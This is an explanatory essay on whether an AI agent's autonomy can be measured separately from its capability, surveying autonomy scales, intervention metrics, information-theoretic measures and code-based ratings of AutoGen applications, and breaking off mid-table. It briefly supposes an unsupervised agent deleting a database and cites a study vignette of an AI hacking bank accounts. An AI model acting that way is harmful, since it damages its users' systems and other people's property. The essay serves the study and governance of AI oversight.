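# Can an AI system's autonomy be measured separately from its capability?

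## What autonomy and capability mean, and what separate measurement would require

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without human involvement. Its capability is how well it performs tasks under favourable conditions. AI regulators, developers and testers often treat these as two properties, so that a system could have a lot of one and little of the other. Whether the two can be measured separately is less settled, because most observations of a system at work reflect both.

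A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, developers adjust the weights repeatedly against examples until the model's outputs are good. Suppose a company puts a model behind a chat window. A user asks how to free up space on a full server, the model produces a list of commands, and the user decides which to run. Now suppose an engineer puts the same model, with the same weights, inside a short program. The program supplies the goal, runs whatever command the model produces, feeds the result back as the next input, and repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is finished. The chat user can reject a bad command, but the program runs it without anyone's approval and could delete a database.

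The engineer left the weights unchanged but added a way of running commands and a loop, and removed the person who used to decide. Removing the person clearly changes the system's autonomy. The loop is harder to classify because it also lets the system see that a command failed and try another, so the system may finish jobs that the chatbot could not. Comparing the two set-ups would show a difference in human involvement and probably in success, but the comparison alone would not show which change caused which difference.

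### The working vocabulary

Engineers call the program around the model a scaffold, or a harness. A tool is a function that the scaffold lets the model call, such as a web search or a command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaffolding in terms of performance, as additional software that helps models and systems perform certain tasks, and gives the example of a calculator that improves a system's mathematics. But developers also write the stopping rules and the requests for approval in the scaffold, so one layer of code sets both how much a system can do and how often it has to ask.

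"Agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. If independence is part of the definition, an agent with low autonomy is close to a contradiction, and the definition settles the question of separate measurement before any measurement is made. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) leaves the question open by defining an agent as a software system that contains one or more models, operates in an environment and takes actions in it. Under that definition, the looped program is an agent however many approvals its owner requires.

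A system's capability usually means its success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Generality is the range of tasks a system can perform. A chess program can be extremely capable but have almost no generality.

An intervention is any point at which a person approves, corrects, answers, stops or takes over. "Human in the loop" commonly describes one arrangement of interventions, and Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that gives the phrase a fairly exact meaning. At the lowest level, the system only recommends actions. With a human in the loop, it proposes an action and proceeds only if the person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless the person steps in. With the human out of the loop, it acts on its own, as the server program does.

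### Aguirre's three properties

One proposal for regulating AI can work only if these properties can be told apart. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) criticizes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people loosely take to mean AI at human level. Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objects that people differ far too much for there to be a human level, and that intelligence has many dimensions, with AI already far ahead on some and behind on others. Aguirre proposes replacing this notion with the intersection of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, roughly what "capability" means above). Aguirre thinks the most acute risks arise where a system is high in all three.

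The legal proposal uses the same three properties. Developers of systems high in all three would face strict liability, paying for harm even if nobody proves them at fault. Developers who can show that a system is weak, narrow or passive would get a safe harbour and face ordinary fault-based liability. Regulation would also tighten with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system strong in one might need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before deployment. A system strong in two would need registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training, and the finished system would need guaranteed bounds on risk and a kill switch that nobody can remove. A further tier, set by computing power alone, would ban the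 very largest systems until there is an international agreement. Aguirre counts self-driving cars as strong in autonomy but not generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as strong in intelligence but not generality. He counts GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, as strong only in generality.

For a model that is already general and at expert level, then, the autonomy rating alone determines which rules apply and who pays when something goes wrong. A regulator would need a way to rate autonomy that doesn't just repeat the intelligence score.

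Aguirre's definitions show how hard this is. A system has strong autonomy if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" long or complex real-world tasks without significant human oversight. "Able to perform" describes competence. Without "can easily be made to perform", a developer could claim the passive safe harbour for a chatbot that any customer might put in a loop in an afternoon. But that phrase makes the rating depend less on how a system operates and more on what its model could do. Read strictly, it makes the server model strong in autonomy even behind the chat window, provided the model is good enough. Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to prevent an extremely general and capable system from being made autonomous.

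Autonomy and capability could still be measured separately even though they rise together, just as height and weight are. But this would require a distinct measure for each, and it is not obvious that either exists.

### Three senses of autonomy

Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" has several meanings. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, which is mainly about military and space robots, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) separate two everyday senses of the word: self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Neither entails the other. Their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than they were allowed to, because failure was so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers managed them closely. They call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine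 run freely in a situation beyond its competence.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same split in corporate software. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, they give each AI agent at ExxonMobil two ratings, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the company allows. They compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature before doing it. They apply the scheme to a data engineering agent already in use, which they rate high on ability but deliberately give a lower permission rating. The separation is less complete than the title suggests, because the permission rating may not exceed the ability rating. That limit is a sensible policy, but a company could ignore it and give an agent more permission than its ability warrants, which is what Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust.

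Feng and colleagues treat autonomy purely as a matter of permission. They define it as the extent to which a developer *designs* an agent to operate without its user, and say the developer can choose this without changing the agent's capabilities or environment. One of their examples is an agent that has only a calculator as a tool but runs unsupervised in the background all day. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates autonomy, meaning who reviews and approves actions, from agency, meaning how far-reaching the available actions are. For example, who approves a deletion does not affect whether it can be reversed.

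Another, older and more demanding idea is that an autonomous system sets its own goals. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) contrasts this with autonomy as a relation of dependence between an agent and others. Bradshaw and colleagues treat goal-setting as a version of self-sufficiency, which seems wrong, because a system can be able to finish every job it is given but never start one on its own.

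That leaves three properties to distinguish. Granted autonomy is what a developer or user permits the system to do without asking. Self-sufficiency is how much work the system can complete correctly without help. Self-initiation is whether the system starts activity that no user, schedule or event triggered.

Imagine an agent in an accounts office. It may pay any invoice without asking. It handles domestic invoices almost perfectly and gets half of the foreign-currency ones wrong. It runs only when an invoice arrives. So its granted autonomy is high, its self-sufficiency depends on the invoice, and it has no self-initiation at all. If the finance director starts requiring a signature on every payment, granted autonomy collapses overnight and nothing else changes. If the supplier installs a better model, self-sufficiency rises and the permissions stay where they were. To show self-initiation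 the agent would have to do something like open negotiations with a supplier on a quiet Sunday, with an empty inbox and no timer running. (A nightly run would not count, since a person set the schedule.)

Of the three, self-sufficiency is the closest to capability, and the two may not be distinct at all. Aguirre calculates that a job of 20 steps, all of which must go right, needs each step to be about 97% reliable to succeed even half the time. At 90% per step the whole job succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Ordinary improvements in competence therefore let a system work unaided for much longer, even if nobody set out to make it more autonomous. And since systems get no help during most benchmarks, their capability and self-sufficiency scores are often the same number.

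### Candidate metrics

Researchers have a handful of quantities that might serve as measures of autonomy. They do not all target the same thing.

| Metric | What an observer records | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | The longest job, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated probability | Self-sufficiency |
| Unsupervised steps | Actions between one human input and the next | Granted autonomy, up to the point where the system gets stuck |
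| Turn duration | Clock time an agent works before it finishes, asks or is interrupted | Granted autonomy and self-sufficiency together |
| Intervention rate | How often a person approves, corrects, answers, stops or takes over | Granted autonomy if a rule requires the intervention, self-sufficiency if a failure prompts it |
| Design rating | What the code and documents allow without approval | Granted autonomy |
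| Activity when idle | What the system does with no request, timer or event | Self-initiation |

The evaluation group METR reports task length as a "time horizon". Design ratings often use levels, such as Feng and colleagues' five roles for the user or Morris and colleagues' scale from tool to agent. Activity when idle has been studied least. Lassiter and Bent describe a "volition" scale that runs from full dependence on prompts to sustained self-direction, but a system earns credit in the middle grades for launching its own sub-plans, which it can do within a task someone else set.

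Which of two agents looks more autonomous can depend on how the intervention rate is calculated. Lassiter and Bent list two formulas for it, though among measures of safety rather than autonomy: the share of tasks in which a person intervened, and the total number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Suppose two agents each do ten tasks of 20 steps. The first needs 12 interventions, all in one task, and the second needs one in every task. By share of tasks, their rates are 10% and 100%, so the first agent looks far more autonomous. Per step, their rates are 6% and 5%, so the first agent looks slightly less autonomous.

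Turn duration has a cruder problem: faster chips shorten it, and nobody would say that the agent had become less autonomous.

Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues think this is a mistake and want autonomy and capability measured separately. The difficulty is knowing when two measurements are really separate.

### Three tests of separate measurement

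Three tests bear on this, and the accounts office can illustrate all of them. The figures are invented.

**The manipulation test** asks whether someone can change autonomy while capability stays fixed, and the reverse. The office puts the same 200 invoices through the same agent twice. In one run a clerk approves each payment, and in the other nobody does. The agent proposes the right payment for 180 invoices both times, so autonomy moved and capability did not. The office has to score the proposals, however, before the clerk touches them. If the clerk catches 16 of the 20 errors and the office scores the payments that actually go out, the supervised run shows 196 correct, and it will look as though supervision made the agent more capable. (If the clerk's rejections go back to the agent as feedback, supervision may really do so, and then capability was never fixed.)

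Next the office keeps the approval rule and installs a better model, which gets 192 right. The clerk still approves all 200 payments, as the rule requires, but the agent now stops to ask a question 9 times instead of 30. Measuring autonomy by counting approvals would show no change, while counting questions would show a large one. Granted autonomy passes this test almost trivially, because the office sets it directly. The test is more informative about metrics that record what happens after the office has set it.

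**The discriminant test** checks whether different measures of autonomy are more closely related to each other than to measures of capability. Psychologists use the same reasoning to check that an anxiety questionnaire isn't just measuring depression. Suppose the office collects a design rating, an intervention rate and a benchmark score for each of a dozen agents, reversing the intervention rate so that a higher number means more autonomy. It then computes the correlations between these measures, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If the two autonomy measures correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.2 with the benchmark, they seem to share something other than capability. Whatever they share is probably capability if they correlate at only 0.3 with each other and at 0.6 with the benchmark.

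Two measures taken from the same activity log will agree partly because they share a source. A design rating and a task length have no particular reason to agree, since the first targets permission and the second self-sufficiency. Failing the discriminant test also does not show that autonomy and capability are inseparable. Offices tend to give their best agents the most freedom, so permission and capability can rise together across an industry even though each can be changed separately. A measure can therefore pass the manipulation test in a laboratory and fail the discriminant test in the field without contradiction.

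**The prediction test** asks whether a measure of autonomy predicts something, such as errors or harm, that capability alone does not. Take two agents that both get 90% of invoices right. One pays everything at once. The other holds any payment above £1,000 for a clerk. Over 1,000 invoices each makes 100 mistakes, and the unsupervised agent sends out all 100. For the other, suppose 30 of the mistakes are above the limit and the clerk catches 24, so that 76 go out, and the 24 that do not are among the most expensive. Capability is identical and the harm is not. With many agents, a researcher could fit an equation such as

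H = a + bC + cA

where H is the harm, C the capability score and A the autonomy measure, and ask whether c differs from zero.

A regulator probably cares most about this test, but everyday records are poorly suited to it. A sensible office lets its agents handle easy invoices on their own and supervises the hard ones. Its logs will then show the freest agents making the fewest mistakes, and c may come out negative even though freedom makes an uncorrected mistake more likely on any given invoice. The office can fix this by assigning invoices to the two agents at random. A researcher who has only the logs has to find a way to adjust for how hard each invoice was instead.

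## Conceptual arguments for and against separating the two

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be separated from capability because a developer can build the same agent in several versions that differ only in what they leave to the user. In their running example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They describe five versions of the agent, all with the same model, tools, computer and request, and name each level after the role that remains for the user.

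| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes on request | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which literature to pursue | Pause the agent and request changes, though perhaps not take over |
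| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve, reject or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The same model could respond differently to an article it cannot open, depending on its autonomy level. At level 2, it reports the problem, and the user decides whether the article is worth getting. At level 4, it asks for a password if there is a login screen and otherwise skips the article. At level 5, it has nobody to ask, so it keeps trying alternatives or changes its plan.

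So granted autonomy can change while the model and tools stay the same, but the quality of the report may change too. A level 2 user who notices the agent inventing references can take over and improve the report, just as the clerk's corrections improved the payments in the accounts office. Feng and colleagues say that small errors can compound when nobody intervenes, but that intervention may make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to follow.

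Showing the reverse requires an agent with a lot of autonomy and little capability. Their unsupervised calculator agent looks like one, and they contrast it with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. This pair separates autonomy from the range of available actions, but it is weaker evidence that autonomy is separate from competence. A program that only does arithmetic gets nearly every sum right, which is why people are happy to leave it alone. A better counterexample would be an agent that got a third of its sums wrong and still ran all day without supervision. Nothing prevents a developer from building one.

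Feng and colleagues give another example from AI companies' safety policies, some of which set risk thresholds by whether a model can complete certain long tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. If a level 5 agent earns money alone and a level 4 agent fails to because it stops to wait for approval, a pass-or-fail policy would rate the level 4 agent safer. Feng and colleagues argue that the two are about equally risky if a user can give that approval with one click.

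This is a convincing criticism of pass-or-fail tests, because such a test counts a missing permission as a missing ability. But it also poses a problem for regulating by autonomy level, since these agents differ in level but hardly at all in risk. How much the approval click matters depends on the user, because a fraudster will approve at once, while a careful owner might refuse and prevent the action. The design level is therefore probably a better guide to the risk of accidents than to the risk of misuse.

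Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. A developer who changed the model, the tools or the environment would have to renew the certificate, because any of these can alter how the agent deals with its user. For example, a new tool that can modify a database creates new occasions for seeking approval. The independence they defend is therefore limited. Capability does not dictate the level, but a level established for one model may not hold for its successor.

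### Levels with competence built in

Other schemes include competence in the autonomy scale itself. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, a system depends entirely on its principal, the person or people it works for. At A.1, it can do a single task by itself, and the principal directly oversees the rest. At A.2, it can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to be ready to take control. At A.3, it can do most tasks but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do all tasks without oversight.

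Each grade combines the share of tasks an agent can do, which depends on its competence, with how closely it is overseen, which depends on its permissions. If an agent could do every task alone but its owner approves every action, its share of tasks would put it near the top of the scale and the oversight would put it near the bottom.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of real systems have the same ambiguity. They put AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3 because it chooses its moves without help but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, partly because people have to check its facts. Better play would not change the reason for AlphaGo's rating, but fewer mistakes would remove one of the reasons for ChatGPT-3.5's. The autonomy ratings still do not simply match the capability ratings. Waymo's self-driving car gets the highest autonomy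 rating of their four systems, A.4, but they rate it less general than either of the language models. They also expect better reasoning to raise an agent's autonomy, because the agent can then get around obstacles without guidance. This is true of self-sufficiency, but it does not follow that better reasoning also raises granted autonomy.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, use separate scales for performance and autonomy but link them. The performance scale runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman", with separate entries for narrow and general systems. The autonomy scale runs from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. The consultant here is the AI, whereas in Feng and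 colleagues' scheme it is the user. For each autonomy level, they list the performance levels that "unlock" it. AI as a consultant is possible with a competent narrow system and likely with an expert narrow system or an emerging general one. A fully autonomous agent is likely only with an exceptional or superhuman general system.

Morris and colleagues use "unlock" in a weak sense, for the level of performance at which people could possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt a given style of use successfully. They write, "Increasing capabilities unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them." They point out that a driving instructor will still want a car that does not drive itself, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere. On this view, capability sets a ceiling on the autonomy that works well, and people can choose any level below it. Feng and colleagues criticize earlier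 frameworks for suggesting that powerful models are useful only at the higher levels, but this does not fairly describe Morris and colleagues' framework.

The real difference between the two schemes is how they classify systems above the ceiling. If a developer puts a mediocre model in a loop, with no approvals and no way for the user to step in, Feng and colleagues would call it a level 5 agent. Morris and colleagues assume that a system at their top level acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. A reckless agent that never consults anyone does not meet that standard, however little supervision it has. A regulator who used Morris and colleagues' scale to decide which systems need watching could therefore miss the worst cases.

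Morris and colleagues also classify requests for help differently from Feng and colleagues. Morris and colleagues list knowing when to ask among the abilities that a benchmark for general intelligence should test, while Feng and colleagues treat seeking approval as a matter of autonomy. An agent that learns to ask at the right moments therefore becomes more capable under the first scheme and may become less autonomous under the second.

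### The assisted evaluation

If autonomy is a design decision, it should be possible to check what the developer decided. One way is to inspect the code, but Feng and colleagues think this misses how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts benchmark tasks with a user, either a person or another AI system, standing by.

The testers first choose a pass mark, such as 80% of tasks correct. They run the agent without help and rate it level 5 if it passes. If it fails, they run it again with the user giving help typical of level 4, such as approving and rejecting actions. If it fails again, the user adds level 3 help, such as feedback and guidance, and so on down the scale. The user logs all their involvement. Once the agent passes, the testers read the logs and assign the level that best matches the help it received. Rating an agent at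 level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and moving up or down.

The problem is that a more competent agent needs less help to reach T. Suppose two agents, A and B, have identical approval settings. Each must ask before any consequential action and may otherwise proceed, so both are level 4 by design. T is 80%, and in the first round the testers approve every action automatically. A gets 85% of the tasks right and receives level 5. B gets 60%. It reaches 72% when a user rejects its bad proposals and 83% when the user also gives feedback, so it receives level 3. The evaluation places two agents with the same design two levels apart, and neither receives its design level.

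Leaving the approval requests unanswered in the first round would not fix the result. Both agents would stall and fail that round, A would pass in the second round at level 4, and B would still end up at level 3.

The ratings also respond to the wrong changes. If B's developer installs a better model, B can reach level 5 with its approval settings unchanged. If A's developer makes it ask before every action, the first round automatically approves all of those requests, and A stays at level 5. If T were raised to 90%, A would lose its level 5 rating although nothing about A had changed. This pattern is close to the opposite of what the manipulation test requires, because the procedure measures self-sufficiency relative to a pass mark.

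It is still useful to know how much help an agent needs, because a developer has to find this out before deciding how much freedom to give it. Feng and colleagues offer the evaluation partly for that purpose, but they also want outside bodies to use it to verify a developer's claim that an agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The evaluation cannot verify that claim, because an agent that needs little help may or may not be allowed to act without it. More help may not even raise the score, if they are right that a confused user can make things worse.

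They first say that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests* in order to succeed, but then describe one that measures how much it *needs*. To measure requests, testers would instead leave the approval settings as the developer shipped them, keep a user available throughout, and count what the agent asks for, whether or not it reaches T.

The approval requests that the rule triggers would show that A and B have identical settings, just as the clerk in the accounts office approved every payment whichever model proposed it. The agents may also ask questions when they are stuck. Over 100 tasks, A might ask 20 times, while B, the weaker agent, might ask 90 times, or only 5 if it rarely notices that it is confused. With only 5 questions, B would look more autonomous than A, although it was just wrong more often without knowing it. The approval count measures granted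 autonomy if testers divide it by the number of actions the rule covers, since a clumsy agent may attempt more of them. The number of voluntary questions depends on competence, how well the agent recognizes its limits, and how readily its developer trained it to ask. Adding the two counts together would again mix granted autonomy with capability.

### Why competence limits unattended length

Aguirre's figures for a 20-step job come from a short piece of algebra, which also explains why competence keeps turning up in measures of autonomy. Suppose a job has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Every step has to be right, and nobody, including the agent, repairs a mistake. If the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of finishing the job correctly is

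P(n) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

The agent has an even chance on a job for which pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so the 50% length is

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets 95.5% of steps right can be expected to finish a job of about 15 steps half the time. At 98%, that length rises to about 34 steps, so a gain of two and a half percentage points more than doubles it. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, this length, n₅₀, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. An owner who wants an 80% chance of success is limited to much shorter jobs, about 5 steps for the weaker agent and 11 for the stronger.

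The formula limits self-sufficiency. An owner can still let the weaker agent run unattended for 1,000 steps, though the run will almost certainly contain a mistake. But if owners decide how long to leave an agent alone by looking at how far it usually gets, the permission they give it also depends on p.

Real errors are not independent. The exact chance of a clean run is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The formula replaces all of these with a single p, which can be badly wrong when some jobs are much harder than others. For example, an agent might get 99.9% of steps right on half of its jobs and 90% on the other half, an average of just under 95%. With that average, the formula gives a 50% length of about 13 steps and less than a 1% chance of finishing a 100-step job. The agent would actually finish about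 45% of 100-step jobs, nearly all of them easy ones, and its 50% length would be about 32 steps. The formula can also overestimate how long an agent will last. If steps get harder as a job goes on, because the agent has more to keep track of, it will fail sooner than its accuracy on early steps suggests.

An early mistake often causes later ones, for example when an agent misreads a file and then builds on the misreading. If we assume mistakes are never repaired, this dependence does not change the chance of success, because the job has already failed at the first mistake. But a researcher who estimates p by averaging over every step in a log, including those after the first mistake, will get too low a value and therefore predict too short a length.

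Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the 95.5% agent catches and fixes half of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 97.75% and its 50% length rises from 15 steps to about 30. Whether it can do this depends partly on the model and partly on whether the scaffold shows it the results of its actions. The formula therefore helps explain why better agents can work alone for longer, but it is unreliable for converting a benchmark score into a number of unattended steps.

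### The case against a single scale

Bradshaw and colleagues, who distinguished self-sufficiency from self-directedness, think that no single ordered scale of autonomy can work. A task force of the US Defense Science Board supported them, advising the Department of Defense to stop debating the definitions of levels. The task force pointed out that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and that the division of labour between person and computer can differ for each. A drone might hold its altitude unaided, follow a route that an operator can redraw, and release weapons only when ordered, all at the same time. A single level for the whole drone would be an average of these.

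Two of the seven objections that Bradshaw and colleagues add bear directly on measurement. One is that levels of autonomy do not have a consistent order. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, and whether it ranks above a machine with the opposite profile depends on how someone weights the two. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by grading only the user's role, but counting interventions can still put their levels out of order. They describe level 2 as having the most frequent communication between user and agent, so counting messages would make a level 2 agent look less autonomous than a level 1 agent.

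The other objection is that autonomy depends on context. A household thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed at the job it was built for, but it would not work outdoors in Antarctica. A self-sufficiency score therefore means little without a stated set of tasks and conditions. A capability score also depends on them, which makes autonomy and capability even harder to tell apart.

Their remaining objections are mostly about design, for instance that levels neglect teamwork between people and machines and give engineers too little guidance. Those may be good reasons not to plan a research programme around levels, but they do not show that levels are a bad measurement, because a measurement can be accurate without guiding design.

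Self-directedness can at least be varied on its own in a story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction and gave each of about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first version, the user chose both the goal, making money, and the means. In the second, the user chose only the goal, and in the third, the AI chose both. Carro and Lagnado meant to hold the AI's efficacy, its generality and the complexity of its goals constant. When the user chose both, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62 on a 100-point scale. When the AI chose the means, they rated the AI as more of a cause, by 80 to 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant further difference.

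This suggests that people consider freedom from direction relevant to responsibility even when they aren't told that the system is more capable. The control is imperfect, because an AI that robs a bank on its own initiative seems to be a better planner than one that follows an order to do so, and participants may have noticed.

### A measure with no notion of competence

Another way to keep competence out is to define autonomy without mentioning tasks at all. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, do this with information theory, in which the entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They divide the world into a system, with state Sₙ at time n, and its environment,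 with state Eₙ. Their first measure of autonomy is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ)

It is how much the system's present state helps an observer predict its next state, if the observer already knows the last m + 1 states of the environment.

Three simple devices illustrate the measure. A doorbell has zero autonomy because it rings exactly when someone presses the button, so an observer who knows when the button is pressed gains nothing from also knowing the bell's present state. A faulty lamp that flickers at random also scores zero, because its present state does not help predict the next one. A warning light that alternates between on and off regardless of its environment scores one bit, because an observer who knows only the environment is completely unsure whether the light will be on next, and learning its present state removes that uncertainty.

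The formula contains only the probabilities of states, with no goal, task or score. It therefore needs no notion of competence, and a clock set an hour wrong is as autonomous as one that is right. But the measure ignores most of what people want to know about an AI agent. An agent stuck alternating between two failing commands scores one bit, the same as the warning light, while an agent that responds to its surroundings exactly as it should may score zero.

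The formula also includes people only as part of the environment, where a user's order counts in the same way as a change in the weather. A researcher could condition on human actions alone, but a supervisor who approves everything supplies no information. An agent with that supervisor would therefore score the same as one with no supervisor, even though the supervisor could have said no.

Bertschinger and colleagues also identify problems with the measure. It works well if the system cannot affect its environment. But if the system fully controls its environment, conditioning on the environment removes credit for what the system itself caused, so they recommend the simpler quantity A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ). Most systems of interest fall between these cases, where correlations alone are not enough to determine which side caused what. For cases where the observer knows how the parts interact, they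 define a causal version. Even this version does not resolve cases where the system and environment jointly determine the next state. Suppose a light will be on at the next step if it is on now or someone is pressing a switch now, but not both. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, neither alone helps predict the light's next state, but together they determine it. The light has one bit of autonomy under A₀ and none under A*.

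Measuring autonomy also requires a line between system and environment, and for a language-model agent the result depends on where that line is drawn. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposes finding such boundaries from data, by looking for groupings that carry information from their past into their future. A model's weights do not change while it works, so what it carries from one step to the next is mostly in the transcript that the scaffold feeds back to it. If the transcript counts as part of the system, an observer can predict a great deal about the system's next state from its present one. Otherwise the system is a fixed set of weights with no changing state, and its autonomy is zero.

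Autonomy scores can also vary with competence even when the definition of autonomy leaves competence out. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, calculated these measures for small programs that learn by trial and error. In one experiment, a program had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which was sometimes hidden from it. In another, it had to collect food on a grid. The autonomy scores rose for most of the training, as the programs got better, and dipped near the end. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the scores dipped because near-optimal behaviour leaves less room for variation. Autonomy made up only a small part of what predicted the programs' next state when the pattern was usually visible and they could copy what they saw, but most of it when the pattern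 was usually hidden and they had to rely on memory.

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) held success constant instead. It used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steer along a path marked with turn symbols, and compared the 97 that completed every training path. In the simplest version of the task, each symbol always meant the same turn. In the others, its meaning changed from trial to trial, so a network could benefit from remembering it. The autonomy measure Aₘ was close to zero in the simplest version and about one bit in the others. Within each version Aₘ hardly varied, although the networks had evolved quite different wiring. Among equally successful agents, the measure therefore mostly reflected the task's demands.

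Other candidate measures did vary between the networks, but not all of them were correlated with each other. A causal version of Aₘ, which Albantakis calculated by setting each network to every possible state instead of only observing it, varied a good deal within each version of the task and had a correlation of 0.70 with the original. Another measure, the share of the direct causes of a network's movements that lay in its internal units, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

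## Rating autonomy from code and documentation

In the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed, an agent has to pass a set of tasks to earn its level, so its competence affects the result. Raters can avoid this by reading the agent's code, settings or manuals, without running it, and recording what it may do without a person. The agent's success rate then cannot affect the score.

### Scoring an application's code

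*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses code to rate the autonomy of applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Reading code costs less than testing and avoids the risk of a running agent doing damage. The paper rates each application on five attributes, two under "impact" (what the system could affect) and three under "oversight" (how people direct and monitor it).

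| Attribute | Group | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Impact | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Impact | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Oversight | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No maximum |
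| Human in the loop | Oversight | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Oversight | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The human-in-the-loop rating comes mainly from one AutoGen setting, `human_input_mode`, which a developer chooses for each agent. With "always", the agent asks for input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop. With "never", it does not wait for human input. Changing "always" to "never" moves an application from the lowest level to the highest, even with the same model and tools. Installing a better model does not change the rating.

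Other parts of the code can complicate this. If a developer gives an agent an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody answers, even if it is set to "always". An application can also contain agents with different settings, such as one that talks to the user and several that work in the background. The scoring guide puts such mixtures at the middle level. Cihon and colleagues describe two of their applications as mixtures, a software development team called Dream Team and a data-analysis program called GraphRAG, but their final scores put Dream Team at the highest level and GraphRAG at the lowest. They mention that the person can be either a fallback or the main source of input. The raters may have taken this into account, which would have meant judging how much the person mattered, a harder task than reading a setting.

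Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight applications got the top level for actions, seven for environment, seven for human in the loop and none for observability. One application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container, but most developers had kept AutoGen's defaults. A rating may therefore reflect a choice by the framework's designers that the application's developer never thought about.

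### Agreement between the raters

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree, so researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of rater pairs that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if the raters picked levels at random, in the same overall proportions they actually used. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters.

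Cihon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 across all attributes, which by a common convention counts as substantial agreement. Kappa for individual attributes ranges from 0.30 to 0.67. The last column below is an estimate of the raw agreement corresponding to each kappa, assuming the raters used the levels in the same proportions as the consensus scores.

| Attribute | Applications at lower / middle / higher | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
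|---|---|---|---|
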